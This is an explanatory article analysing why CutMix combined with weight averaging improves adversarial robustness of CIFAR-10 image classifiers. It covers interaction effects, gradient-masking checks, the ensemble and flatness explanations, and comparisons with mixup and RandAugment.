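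Testing each change separately would therefore have been misleading, because CutMix alone looks slightly harmful and averaging alone looks like a small improvement. But someone who adopted averaging first and then tried CutMix would have seen a gain of 3.06 points.

The interaction estimate of 4.19 points is uncertain, and reporting it to two decimals overstates its precision. If CutMix alone is exactly as good as pad and crop, as the PGD curves roughly indicate, the interaction is 3.06 points. For patches of a fixed size, the earlier version's gain of 3.14 points implies an interaction of about 2.4 points.

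The baseline is also somewhat uncertain. One caption gives 53.66% as the result for pad and crop without averaging, but the legend of another figure gives the same number as the result *with* averaging for mixup at α = 0, which is the same as no mixup. If the legend is right, the true baseline without averaging was probably lower, and averaging helped pad and crop by more than 0.78 points. If it helped by 1.41 points, as in the 2020 experiments of Gowal and colleagues, the interaction would be about 3.6, which is well above zero, as are the other estimates.

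The gain with averaging is much more certain. Rebuffi and colleagues trained ten networks with weight averaging for each type of augmentation, and these scored 54.44% ± 0.39 with pad and crop and 57.50% ± 0.24 with CutMix. If those ranges are standard deviations, the gap of 3.06 points is about twenty times its standard error. The other figures in the paper come from the better of two networks, where a difference of less than half a point could easily be chance.

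The comparison slightly favours CutMix because the team used a decay rate of 0.999, the best rate for CutMix, for both methods. Pad and crop, the baseline, did best at 0.9925, which averages over a much shorter period. Using that rate for the baseline would have reduced the gap somewhat.

### Other augmentations with averaging

CutMix was the best single augmentation, but others also beat pad and crop once the team averaged the weights. Cutout gave a clear improvement, as did RICAP, which combines patches from four images, and SmoothMix, which also mixes images by region. These three and CutMix raised clean accuracy by 1.54 points on average.

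Mixup helped less, beating the baseline by 0.91 points according to the main text, or by 1.18 points if calculated from the 55.62% reported in the appendix. The team used much weaker mixup than Rice and colleagues had chosen, with α = 0.2 instead of 1.4.

With weight averaging, cutout reached higher robust accuracy than mixup, even though mixup prevented robust overfitting and cutout did not. Averaging improved cutout less, but cutout's individual networks were better to begin with. An augmentation therefore needs to keep robust accuracy both high and steady, and only CutMix did so among the three.

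The learned augmentations also improved. AutoAugment, which had scored 0.4 points below the baseline in 2020, reached 55.68% with averaging. RandAugment reached 55.46% after Rebuffi and colleagues tuned how many operations it applied and how strongly. Both are about a point above pad and crop. But in a workshop version of the paper from earlier in 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues reported that both policies reduced robust accuracy even with averaging. These gains seem to depend on details of the set-up, and they are weaker evidence than the CutMix result.

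### Larger and smaller networks

Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the comparison on six networks, all with weight averaging. The two numbers in a name such as WRN-34-20 are the network's depth and width.

| Network | Clean accuracy, pad and crop → CutMix | Robust accuracy, pad and crop → CutMix | Robust gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% → 80.57% | 50.52% → 52.28% | 1.76 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% → 83.35% | 52.52% → 54.80% | 2.28 |
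| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% → 86.09% | 54.44% → 57.50% | 3.06 |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.89% → 86.18% | 55.13% → 58.09% | 2.96 |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.80% → 87.80% | 55.69% → 59.25% | 3.56 |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% → 87.25% | 57.17% → 60.07% | 2.90 |

The largest network, with 267 million weights, set a new record for training without outside data. The previous best, a network with the same architecture from Gowal and colleagues, scored 57.14%, and the paper's headline gain of 2.93 points is measured against that score. The table shows a gain of 2.90 points because it compares against a retrained baseline.

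With CutMix, the WRN-28-10 reached 57.50% robust accuracy, slightly above the 57.17% of the pad-and-crop WRN-70-16, which has more than seven times as many weights. When weight averaging was already in use, switching to CutMix therefore raised robust accuracy about as much as this increase in size. It also takes far less computation, because pasting patches adds almost none and the network is no slower to run.

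The two smallest networks became more robust but lost clean accuracy. ResNet-18 gained 1.76 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.55 points of clean accuracy, which many users would not consider an improvement. A larger β in TRADES can also increase robustness while lowering clean accuracy, so part of ResNet-18's robustness gain may reflect the same tradeoff. Training it with pad and crop and a larger β would show how much.

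Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, attribute this pattern to capacity. Adversarial training is already harder than ordinary training, because the network has to give the correct answer and also keep it stable around every image. Augmentation then adds more varied images to fit. They support the argument with a bound from the theory of learning across different kinds of data:

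test error ≤ error on augmented images + ½d + λ

Here d measures how different the augmented images are from the test images, and λ is the lowest total error that a single network of the given type can reach on both sets. A larger network can reduce both λ and the error on augmented images, so augmentation can help it more.

This explanation is plausible, and Addepalli and colleagues present it as a conjecture. The bound is only an upper limit on test error, so it can't prove that a small network will do badly. The results suggest that capacity matters for the smaller networks, since ResNet-34 gains more than ResNet-18 and loses less clean accuracy. Among the Wide ResNets, the gain stays near three points while the number of weights grows more than sevenfold, so capacity beyond that of the WRN-28-10 seems to make little difference.

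### Other attack limits and datasets

The method also worked under the ℓ2 limit and on three other datasets, though the gain on SVHN was very small. All the networks in this table used weight averaging. TinyImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes.

| Setting | Network | Clean accuracy, pad and crop → CutMix | Robust accuracy, pad and crop → CutMix | Robust gain (points) |
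|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit 128/255 | WRN-28-10 | 88.60% → 91.35% | 72.56% → 76.12% | 3.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit 128/255 | WRN-70-16 | 90.90% → 92.43% | 74.50% → 76.66% | 2.16 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 59.05% → 62.97% | 28.75% → 30.50% | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 59.65% → 65.76% | 30.62% → 33.24% | 2.62 |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 53.27% → 53.69% | 21.83% → 23.83% | 2.00 |
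| SVHN, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 92.87% → 94.52% | 56.83% → 57.32% | 0.49 |

Under the ℓ2 limit, the smaller CutMix network again beat the larger baseline, this time by 1.6 points. These results are less surprising than the ℓ∞ ones, because Wu and colleagues had already found that mixup raised the best ℓ2 checkpoint by about a point without weight averaging.

On CIFAR-100, the larger network gained six points of clean accuracy and 2.62 points of robust accuracy. It scored 32.43% under full AutoAttack, compared with 30.03% for the earlier network of Gowal and colleagues. The robust gain is slightly smaller than on CIFAR-10 in points, but for the WRN-70-16 it is larger as a share of the baseline's robust accuracy, at about 9% compared with 5%. One might expect augmentation to help more on CIFAR-100 because it has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10.

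The SVHN gain of 0.49 points is too small to distinguish from chance with two runs per setting. Rebuffi and colleagues expected a weak result because many SVHN pictures show several digits of a house number, while the label refers to only one. A patch from another picture can add more digits, leaving the network with little information about which ones the mixed label refers to. CutMix still raised clean accuracy by 1.65 points.

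### Checks for gradient masking

A sudden gain of three points could come from gradient masking, in which a network looks robust only because the attack has no useful gradient to follow. CutMix and weight averaging affect only training, so the finished classifier is an ordinary network, with no random or non-differentiable step added to obstruct an attack. Training can still produce a network with misleading gradients, however, so the team ran several checks.

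They first applied the four parts of AutoAttack in sequence. Each column shows the accuracy that remained after adding another attack.

| Network | PGD with cross-entropy | + targeted PGD | + FAB | + Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CutMix | 61.01% | 57.61% | 57.61% | 57.61% |
| WRN-70-16, CutMix | 62.65% | 60.07% | 60.07% | 60.07% |
| WRN-70-16, Gowal and colleagues | 59.39% | 57.21% | 57.20% | 57.20% |

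Square Attack is the most informative part of this test because it uses no gradients. If the CutMix networks had merely hidden their gradients, Square Attack should have fooled them on some images that the gradient-based attacks had missed, but it found none. The stronger attacks reduced the large CutMix network's lead over the earlier one, but it still led by 2.87 points after all four attacks, compared with 3.26 after the first.

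The other checks used the large CutMix network. Rebuffi and colleagues raised the attack limit in stages from 0 to 64/255, and robust accuracy fell steadily. High accuracy under very large perturbations would have been suspicious, because a large enough limit lets the attacker change the picture beyond recognition. They also varied the number of attack steps from 5 to 1,000. Accuracy stopped falling after about 50 steps, so their usual 100-step attacks were long enough.

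Finally, they plotted the loss around the first two test images and found smooth surfaces. They acknowledged that such plots are hard to interpret. Two images out of 10,000 also can't show much about the network, and the Square Attack result is much stronger evidence. DeepMind also released its training code, so other researchers can train similar networks and test them with their own attacks.

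## How does weight averaging turn augmentation into higher robust accuracy?

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the gain by treating the averaged network as an ensemble. Snapshots from a CutMix run are about equally robust but make mistakes on different images, so combining them corrects some of the mistakes. Other researchers attribute the success of weight averaging to flatness, meaning that the average lies in a region where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. The two explanations overlap more than they conflict, but neither easily explains why averaging helped most when the network was trained without augmentation.

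### The ensemble argument

An ordinary ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Training several networks adversarially takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020) also pointed out that if the training attack targets each network separately, the networks don't train on the perturbations that would fool the ensemble, but if it targets the ensemble, each network trains against a weaker attack. They avoided this choice by averaging weights from a single training run.

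The ensemble argument of Rebuffi and colleagues has three premises:

1. Snapshots from one run are about equally robust.
2. They make mistakes on different images.
3. Averaging their weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their predictions.

Augmentation matters mainly because of the first premise: CutMix keeps robust accuracy level after the learning rate drops, while pad and crop does not.

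### From averaged predictions to averaged weights

The third premise is the least obvious, because a network's output is a complicated function of its weights. It holds approximately when the snapshots are close together.

Suppose there are several snapshots with weights θᵢ, and snapshot i has a share aᵢ in the average, with the shares adding up to 1. The averaged weights are θ̄ = Σ aᵢθᵢ, and each snapshot deviates from them by dᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄. A Taylor expansion around θ̄ gives the output of each snapshot on an image x:

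f(x; θᵢ) ≈ f(x; θ̄) + J dᵢ + ½ dᵢᵀ H dᵢ

J contains the first derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and H contains the second derivatives. Now multiply each snapshot's output by its share and add the results. Deviations from an average cancel, so Σ aᵢdᵢ = 0 and the terms with J disappear:

Σ aᵢ f(x; θᵢ) ≈ f(x; θ̄) + ½ Σ aᵢ dᵢᵀ H dᵢ

The left-hand side is the ensemble's prediction, and f(x; θ̄) is the weight-averaged network's prediction. They are equal to first order, and the ensemble argument neglects the remaining term, which is second order in the deviations. Halving the distances between snapshots shrinks this term to a quarter of its size but only halves the disagreements between snapshots, which come from J dᵢ. Snapshots can therefore be far enough apart to disagree and still close enough for the approximation to work.

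Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) made this argument for ordinary training in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* and checked it by comparing predicted class probabilities. Successive snapshots differed by 0.126 on average, and the weight-averaged network differed from the ensemble by 0.079. The approximation error was smaller than the disagreement between snapshots, but still more than 60% of it.

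The cancellation also requires the ensemble to give each snapshot the same share as the weight average does. *Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proves a version of this condition. A running average favours recent weights, so it matches an ensemble that favours recent snapshots by the same amount. It generally still has a first-order difference from an ensemble that gives every snapshot an equal vote.

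Rebuffi and colleagues support the third premise differently. They cite the finding that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear, and note that weight averaging and ensembling are equivalent under linearity. Their argument needs the output to be linear in the weights, but the cited finding is about linearity in the input, meaning that a slight change to the image changes the output roughly in proportion.

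A network with two weights shows the difference. Its output is u · v · x, which is exactly linear in the input x. One snapshot has weights (u, v) = (1, 3) and another has (3, 1), so both output 3x, and so does their ensemble. The averaged weights are (2, 2), which give 4x. The ensemble's output minus the averaged network's is −x, which is the neglected second-order term. Real networks also multiply weights from successive layers, so linearity in the input can't establish the third premise. The closeness of the snapshots is a better reason to believe it.

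### When averaging corrects mistakes

Averaging weights would not always help, even if it were the same as averaging predictions. In a problem with two classes, define the margin as the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. The table gives the margins of three snapshots on three attacked images, where the attack has found the worst perturbation for each snapshot separately.

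| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot 1 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Snapshot 2 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Snapshot 3 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Each snapshot gets two images out of three right, but the average gets all three right.

If every −1 were −5 instead, the snapshots would be just as accurate and still err on different images, but each average margin would be (−5 + 2 + 2)/3, or about −0.33. The ensemble would then get every image wrong if a single perturbation were the worst one for all three snapshots. So the snapshots need to make different mistakes, and the correct ones also need to outweigh the wrong one. Averaging also can't help if all three snapshots fail on the same image by similar margins.

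Ensembles do have one advantage under attack: the attacker must choose a single perturbation for all the snapshots, and the one that hurts one snapshot most may hurt another less. The ensemble's lowest margin is therefore at least as high as the average of the snapshots' separate lowest margins. The ensemble is certain to withstand the attack in the first example and might withstand it in the second.

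### How much do the snapshots disagree?

Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from a CutMix run without weight averaging. The snapshots' robust accuracies were within a quarter of a percentage point of each other, which supports the first premise. Each snapshot made about 4,700 errors on the 10,000 test images. On average, 888 of these, nearly a fifth, were on images that the other two snapshots both got right.

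A majority vote gives a rough idea of what this disagreement is worth. The vote corrects an image that only one snapshot gets wrong, but it also overrules the one correct snapshot when the other two fail. Compared with an average snapshot, the gain is

(images that exactly one gets wrong − images that exactly two get wrong) / 3

There are about 3 × 888 = 2,664 images that exactly one snapshot gets wrong. The vote would gain 8.9 points if there were no images that exactly two get wrong, and nothing if there were also 2,664 of those. A real vote could do somewhat better than this count, because the attacker would need one perturbation that fools two snapshots at once. The figure of 888 is therefore compatible with the five-point gain from averaging but isn't enough to predict it.

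The count also can't show that CutMix makes snapshots more diverse, because Rebuffi and colleagues report no matching count for pad and crop. They also don't say how many epochs separated the snapshots. The running average covers roughly the last ten epochs, and snapshots from further apart would probably disagree more than the ones it combines.

Rebuffi and colleagues' experiment with pairs of networks does compare the two augmentations. The CutMix pair mentioned earlier, whose predictions they averaged, scored 56.35%, 3.82 points more than a single network. A pad-and-crop pair scored 55.69%, 1.25 points more than the 54.44% they give for a single network. They conclude that CutMix promotes more diversity between runs.

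The two gains from ensembling may not have comparable baselines. The pad-and-crop baseline of 54.44% is also the reported result for pad and crop with weight averaging, while the single CutMix network, at about 52.5%, clearly didn't use weight averaging. If the pad-and-crop pair didn't use it either, its baseline should be 53.66%, which makes its gain 2.03 points. CutMix's gain would still be larger, but by 1.8 points instead of 2.6.

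Weight averaging reached 57.50% robust accuracy with CutMix, against 56.35% for the pair of networks, but only 54.44% with pad and crop, against 55.69% for the pair. This fits the ensemble argument that averaging many good snapshots can beat a pair of networks, but may not if some of the snapshots are overfitted.

### How far back should the average reach?

The decay rate τ controls how many snapshots the average effectively includes. Its reach is about 1/(1 − τ) training steps. CIFAR-10 takes about 98 steps per epoch at 512 images per step, so the two most important settings convert as follows:

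| Decay rate τ | Reach in steps | Reach in epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9925 | about 133 | about 1.4 |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | about 10 |

When Rebuffi and colleagues varied τ, the pad-and-crop network was most robust at 0.9925 and got worse with longer averages, while the CutMix network kept improving. According to them, a longer average adds diversity but, once overfitting starts, also adds less robust snapshots. With CutMix there is little or no overfitting, so nothing offsets the benefit of more snapshots.

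This is some of the best evidence for the ensemble argument, because the two augmentations respond to the same change in opposite ways. But the timing of the learning-rate drop may also contribute. A pad-and-crop network is at its best for only a short time after the drop. Ten epochs later, an average with τ = 0.999 still gives 37% of its weight to parameters from before the drop, compared with less than 0.1% at τ = 0.9925, so the longer average may change too slowly to capture the peak. A CutMix network does not decline after the drop, so a slow average has time to catch up.

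Wang and Wang instead attribute the late decline of averaged networks to a loss of diversity. They found that the outputs of recent snapshots differed less as training went on, with a further drop after each cut in the learning rate. Once the learning rate was low enough, averaging brought no further benefit. They also raised a fair objection to the explanation based on overfitted snapshots. In the middle of training, averaging inferior networks produces a better one, so worse individual networks alone should not make averaging fail later.

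Small steps could make successive snapshots more alike in the same run in which overfitting makes them less robust. In the CutMix run of Rebuffi and colleagues, the snapshots still disagreed on many images, but the learning rate had dropped only once, to a tenth of its starting value. Counting the disagreements in a pad-and-crop run after the same drop would help separate the two causes.

*MEAT* (2024) attributes the decline to extreme weight values in overfitted snapshots. It replaces the average with the median of each weight over past snapshots, which is less sensitive to outliers, and this reduced the robust overfitting that remained with averaging. But deviations from a median don't generally sum to zero, so the first-order argument linking weight averaging to an ensemble no longer applies. If a median works at least as well as an average, resemblance to an ensemble can't be the only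 reason averaging helps.

### The large gain without augmentation

The result for the network trained without any augmentation, not even pad and crop, is hard to reconcile with Rebuffi and colleagues' hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the network should have overfitted quickly and benefited least from averaging, but it gained more than the CutMix network did.

The results fit another pattern better, in which averaging helps most when the single network is weak:

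| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without averaging | Gain from averaging (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 7.47 |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | about 5.0 |
| Pad and crop | 53.66% | 0.78 |

Mixup also fits this pattern, since its single networks were worse than those trained with pad and crop and gained more from averaging. Some of this pattern arises because a low starting score leaves more room for improvement. Averaging alone did not match the benefit of augmentation, since the averaged network trained without augmentation still had almost four points lower robust accuracy than the single network trained with pad and crop.

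Averaging probably helps by removing noise. At a high learning rate, every step is large, so the weights keep jumping around a good solution. Lowering the learning rate lets them settle. Averaging has a similar effect because the jumps partly cancel, and *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) suggests that it may act as a proxy for lowering the learning rate.

Weight averaging would be especially useful in adversarial training because robust overfitting begins soon after the learning rate is cut. A network trained without augmentation may be too noisy before the cut and overfitted almost immediately after, so no single checkpoint is good. A running average of the weights can stabilize while the learning rate is still high. Gowal and colleagues saw something like this in 2020, when their averaged network reached about 50% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD early in training.

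The ensemble argument can partly accommodate this. Before the learning rate drops, snapshots may be similarly robust and very diverse, even without augmentation. If the best averaged checkpoint came from that period, its snapshots met the first two premises. The hypothesis would then have to refer to the stretch of training that the average covers instead of the whole run. The epochs of the two checkpoints would help test this, but Rebuffi and colleagues don't report them.

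Noise may also explain part of CutMix's gain. Random patches and mixed labels make each training step less predictable, and Rebuffi and colleagues lowered the learning rate only once. Lowering it a second time would help test this explanation. If the single CutMix network then matched the averaged one's robust accuracy, averaging would mostly have had the same effect as a lower learning rate. If the single network remained much less robust without overfitting, the disagreement between snapshots would seem more important.

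### Flatter minima

The flatness explanation starts from the fact that the loss on training images and the loss on new images are lowest at slightly different weights. If the training loss rises steeply around its minimum, this small shift can greatly increase the loss on new images, whereas in a wide, flat region it increases the loss only slightly.

Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of such a region, while averaging the weights from several points in training gives a solution closer to the centre. When they moved away from each solution in ten random directions, error rose much more slowly around the averaged weights. The averaged network often had a slightly higher training loss but a lower test error, and it improved CIFAR-100 accuracy by more than 1.3 points.

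The 2018 method of Izmailov and colleagues kept the learning rate constant or repeatedly raised it, so that the weights explored more of the region. Rebuffi and colleagues used a running average with a falling learning rate, which Izmailov and colleagues said performs about the same as ordinary training without averaging. Averaging therefore improved adversarial training more than the 2018 work would suggest, perhaps because robust overfitting leaves more to correct.

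*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied the flatness argument to adversarial training. It combined weight averaging with distillation, in which a network learns to match the output probabilities of already trained networks, called teachers. According to *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), one teacher was trained adversarially and the other with ordinary training. Across five datasets and several attack and training methods, robust accuracy rose by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points. Because weight averaging and distillation were used together, these results don't show how much averaging contributed or whether flatness caused the gains.

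Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured flatness directly in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They changed a network's weights at random, by up to half the size of each layer's weights, and recorded how much the loss on attacked images rose. They also searched for the most harmful weight change within a much smaller limit. Across many training methods, networks with a smaller average rise under random changes also had a lower robust loss, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation for the most harmful change was 0.54.

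Their results for averaging itself give less support to the flatness explanation. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Lower is better in every column, and the flatness figures are for the end of training.

| Method | Final robust error | Early-stopped robust error | Average rise in loss | Worst rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.8% | 54.6% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weight averaging | 60.0% | 53.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
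| AutoAugment | 54.0% | 53.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |

In these runs, weight averaging reduced robust error but left the network slightly less flat than the baseline, by the flatness measure that correlates best with robustness. AutoAugment made the network much flatter and prevented robust overfitting, although it had not reduced the late decline in Carmon and colleagues' experiments.

This is only moderate evidence against the flatness explanation. By the end of training, the averaged network had overfitted badly and was seven points worse than its best checkpoint. Stutz and colleagues found that networks become less flat as they overfit, so an averaged network at its peak, or one trained with CutMix, could well be flatter. They also measured robust error on only 1,000 images, which makes the early-stopped difference of 1.6 points uncertain.

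Wang and Wang plotted a smoother loss surface for an averaged network than for the best individual network, and a steep surface for an averaged network that had deteriorated. Such plots are weaker evidence than measurements, because Stutz and colleagues found that the same network can look flat in random directions and sharp in the directions that increase the loss most.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) connects augmentation with flatness. Yoo and Yoon observe that a small change to an image can have the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights, so a network with a low loss on all the slightly altered versions of an image should also have a low loss for a range of nearby weights. They prove that if an augmentation can produce every image within some small distance of the original, training with it leads to solutions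 at least as flat as training without it. On CIFAR-10, AugMix reduced a measure of sharpness from 1.01 to 0.52, and RandAugment reduced it to 0.46.

The theory doesn't cover the main result about CutMix. Yoo and Yoon exclude augmentations that change labels, such as mixup, and CutMix changes them too. Cutout keeps the label, but the theory also requires an augmentation to be able to produce every image near the original, and blanking out squares can't do that. Yoo and Yoon also didn't use adversarial training. Under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, their networks had error rates above 98% with or without augmentation, so greater flatness alone gave no useful protection.

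### Do the two explanations compete?

They are mostly two descriptions of the same improvement. Apply the earlier expansion to the loss on new images instead of the network's output, with the attack's perturbations held fixed:

average loss of the snapshots − loss of the averaged network ≈ ½ Σ aᵢ dᵢᵀ K dᵢ

K measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. On the flatness view, the snapshots lie around the sides of a bowl in the loss surface, and their average is lower, near the centre. The gain from averaging is large if the snapshots are spread out in directions where the loss curves sharply.

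If the outputs are nearly linear in the weights, spread in a steep direction is the same thing as disagreement between the snapshots' outputs, and the same sum measures both. An ensemble gains from this disagreement because cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, so averaging them gives a lower loss than the snapshots have on average. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) likewise treats weight averaging and ensembling as relying on similar principles. Removing noise also fits this formula, because training noise is one source of the spread.

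The formula describes loss, so robust accuracy need not improve by the same amount. It also compares the averaged network with the average snapshot, so if many snapshots have overfitted, their average can outperform them and still be worse than an earlier checkpoint. This may explain why averaging stops helping late in training, a question Wang and Wang raised.

The explanations disagree about whether the position of the averaged weights matters in itself. If averaging works only as a low-compute ensemble, averaging the *predictions* of the same snapshots should work about as well. If a central, flat position brings an extra benefit, the weight average should be better. Wang and Wang report that their weight-averaged network was more robust than an ensemble of predictions, which favours an extra benefit, but their ensemble consisted of different classifiers. A cleaner test would take the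 snapshots from one CutMix run, give each snapshot the same share in both averages, and attack each averaged model separately.

A flat training loss doesn't guarantee that nearby weights are robust. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) examines catastrophic overfitting, a failure that can occur in training with a single-step attack. The training loss hardly changes along the direction in weight space from the robust solution to the failed one.

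The method in that paper monitors robustness during training and resets the network towards its weight average when robustness fails. This works only while the average is robust, so the method adds terms to the loss to keep it robust. Constantly pulling the network towards the average, even moderately, ruined training because it also undid useful learning. Rebuffi and colleagues avoided that problem by leaving the average out of the training updates.

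## Why does CutMix help more than mixup?

Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that CutMix does better than mixup because pasting keeps edges and textures intact inside each patch, while blending distorts them across the whole image. This explanation fits their ranking of augmentations, but their tests of single image operations only partly support it. Addepalli and colleagues later gained from augmentations that change colour, brightness and contrast, so an augmentation can help without preserving all low-level image properties.

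### The ranking with weight averaging

All the networks in this table are WRN-28-10s with averaged weights.

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy | Gain over pad and crop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pad and crop | 54.44% | – |
| RandAugment | 55.46% | 1.02 |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | 55.62% | 1.18 |
| AutoAugment | 55.68% | 1.24 |
| RandAugment without three operations | 56.51% | 2.07 |
| CutMix | 57.50% | 3.06 |
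| CutMix + RandAugment without three operations | 58.09% | 3.65 |

Mixup, AutoAugment and the full RandAugment are effectively tied, since their 0.22-point spread is within the normal variation between runs. Cutout, RICAP and SmoothMix appear only in a plot, where they lie between mixup and CutMix.

Cutout beat mixup in this ranking without adding a second picture or changing the label, so an augmentation needs neither to do better than mixup. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), SmoothMix extends CutMix by smoothing the sharp edges that pasting creates. CutMix did better than SmoothMix with those edges left in, so they don't seem to do much harm.

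### How strong should the augmentation be?

Rebuffi and colleagues also varied the strength of each augmentation. With mixup, robust accuracy was highest at α = 0.2 and fell steadily as α rose. At 0.2, the fainter image makes up only about 10% of the blend on average, so most training images look almost normal.

Cutout and CutMix worked best with large windows, about 20 pixels on a side. A window that size has 39% of the image's area, but it covers only about 28% of the image on average because it often extends past the edge. In an earlier version of the paper, cutout's best size was 18 pixels. In the main CutMix experiments, the patches varied randomly in size and covered about a third of the image on average.

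Mixup at α = 1.4, the strength Rice and colleagues chose in 2020, also takes about 28% of the average image from the fainter picture. So replacing roughly a quarter of the image worked well when confined to one region, but blending in a similar share across the whole image was too much. Rice and colleagues probably preferred strong mixup because they seem to have judged it at the end of training, when preventing overfitting matters most.

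Rebuffi and colleagues, much like Rice and colleagues, argue that weak mixup blends don't prevent robust overfitting and that strong ones are so unlike real photographs that the network struggles to fit them.

### The low-level feature hypothesis

Rebuffi and colleagues hypothesise that an augmentation improves robustness only if it preserves low-level features, which are simple local properties of an image such as edges, texture and colour. They don't explain why this would matter under attack, but the attack limit suggests a reason.

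Suppose the pixels on the two sides of an edge differ by 40 brightness levels. If mixup gives this image a 30% weight, the difference shrinks to 12 levels. The attacker can darken one side by 8 levels and brighten the other by 8, erasing a difference of up to 16. The edge can therefore vanish, even though 30% of the label still depends on that image. Inside a CutMix patch, the edge keeps its 40-level difference, and at least 24 levels remain after the attack.

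This makes it plausible that blending is especially harmful in adversarial training. But blending weakens large shapes and fine texture by the same proportion, so we can't conclude from mixup's poor result that low-level features are what matters.

Some evidence also suggests that robust networks make little use of fine detail. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) removed most of the high frequencies (rapidly varying patterns) from test images. The clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell only from 76.67% to 74.18%. If such a network hardly needs fine texture, preserving that texture is unlikely to explain much of CutMix's success. This objection applies less to strong edges, because they also contain low frequencies (slowly varying patterns).

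Huang and colleagues proposed that cutout hurts robustness because it deletes some of the low-frequency information that robust networks rely on. In their tests, CutMix had no advantage over mixup, and cutout did worst. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 40.9% with mixup, 40.7% with CutMix and 36.5% with cutout, compared with 42.1% with none of the three.

Their network was a ResNet-20, far smaller than a WRN-28-10, and they don't mention weight averaging. Mixup and CutMix each lowered its clean accuracy by about 12 points, which suggests that the network was too small to fit the augmented images. These results are a reason to doubt that CutMix is always better, but they provide little evidence about large networks with averaged weights.

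### Testing RandAugment's operations separately

Rebuffi and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by training a WRN-28-10 with one of RandAugment's image operations at a time, at strengths 3 and 5. They measured robust accuracy on their held-out images. The table shows how far robust accuracy for some of the 15 operations was from the median, which was 53.61% at strength 3 and 53.81% at strength 5.

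| Operation | Effect on the image | Strength 3 (points) | Strength 5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | Turns it into a negative | −6.84 | −5.18 |
| Posterize | Reduces the number of brightness levels | −0.59 | −4.20 |
| Solarize | Inverts only the brighter pixels | −2.15 | +0.49 |
| Rotate | Turns it by some angle | +0.20 | −0.39 |
| Brightness | Makes it lighter or darker | +0.98 | +0.59 |
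| Contrast | Raises or lowers contrast | +1.17 | +0.20 |

Invert, Posterize and Solarize did the most damage, which Rebuffi and colleagues cite in support of their hypothesis. Posterize fits the hypothesis well because it turns smooth shading into flat bands with false edges between them.

Invert, the most harmful operation, is a less convincing example. It keeps every edge in the same place and with the same contrast, and reverses only the colours and the direction of change across each edge. The hypothesis can explain Invert's result if these count as low-level features, but then changing brightness and contrast should also do some harm. Those operations came out slightly above the median, and rotation, which leaves colours alone, did no better.

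The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. There were only 1,024 held-out images, so a lead of 1.17 points is 12 images. Invert has no strength setting, so its two runs should have differed only by chance, but their robust accuracies were almost two points apart. By that standard, Invert and the stronger version of Posterize are clearly harmful, while it is doubtful whether Solarize is.

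Removing all three operations raised robust accuracy from 55.46% to 56.51%, after a search over the same 12 combinations of strength and number of operations as before. That is still a point below CutMix, although the remaining operations don't blend images. Adding this reduced RandAugment to CutMix gave 58.09%, 0.59 points more than CutMix alone. The gain may be real, but 58.09% is the best result from another search over 12 settings.

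### Does CutMix win because its images are more varied?

Rebuffi and colleagues gave a different explanation in an earlier version of the paper. They generated 10,000 images with each augmentation and looked for each image's closest match among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares images by the internal features of a neural network.

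| Source of images | Closest match in training set | Closest match in test set | Closest match among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 95.93% | 0.32% | 3.75% |
| Cutout | 94.15% | 0.22% | 5.63% |
| CutMix | 84.04% | 4.45% | 11.51% |
| Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 30.12% | 29.20% | 40.68% |

An ideal augmentation would produce images that are as close to test images as to training images. CutMix comes closest of the three, though it still falls far short of real images from outside the training set. Its advantage could therefore come partly from greater variety.

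But variety doesn't explain why cutout beats mixup, because the images they produce are almost equally close to the training set. A better explanation is that cutout keeps part of the image intact. The two explanations are compatible, and CutMix may do best because it adds new content while leaving each piece recognisable. Rebuffi and colleagues noted that image quality and labels matter as well as variety.

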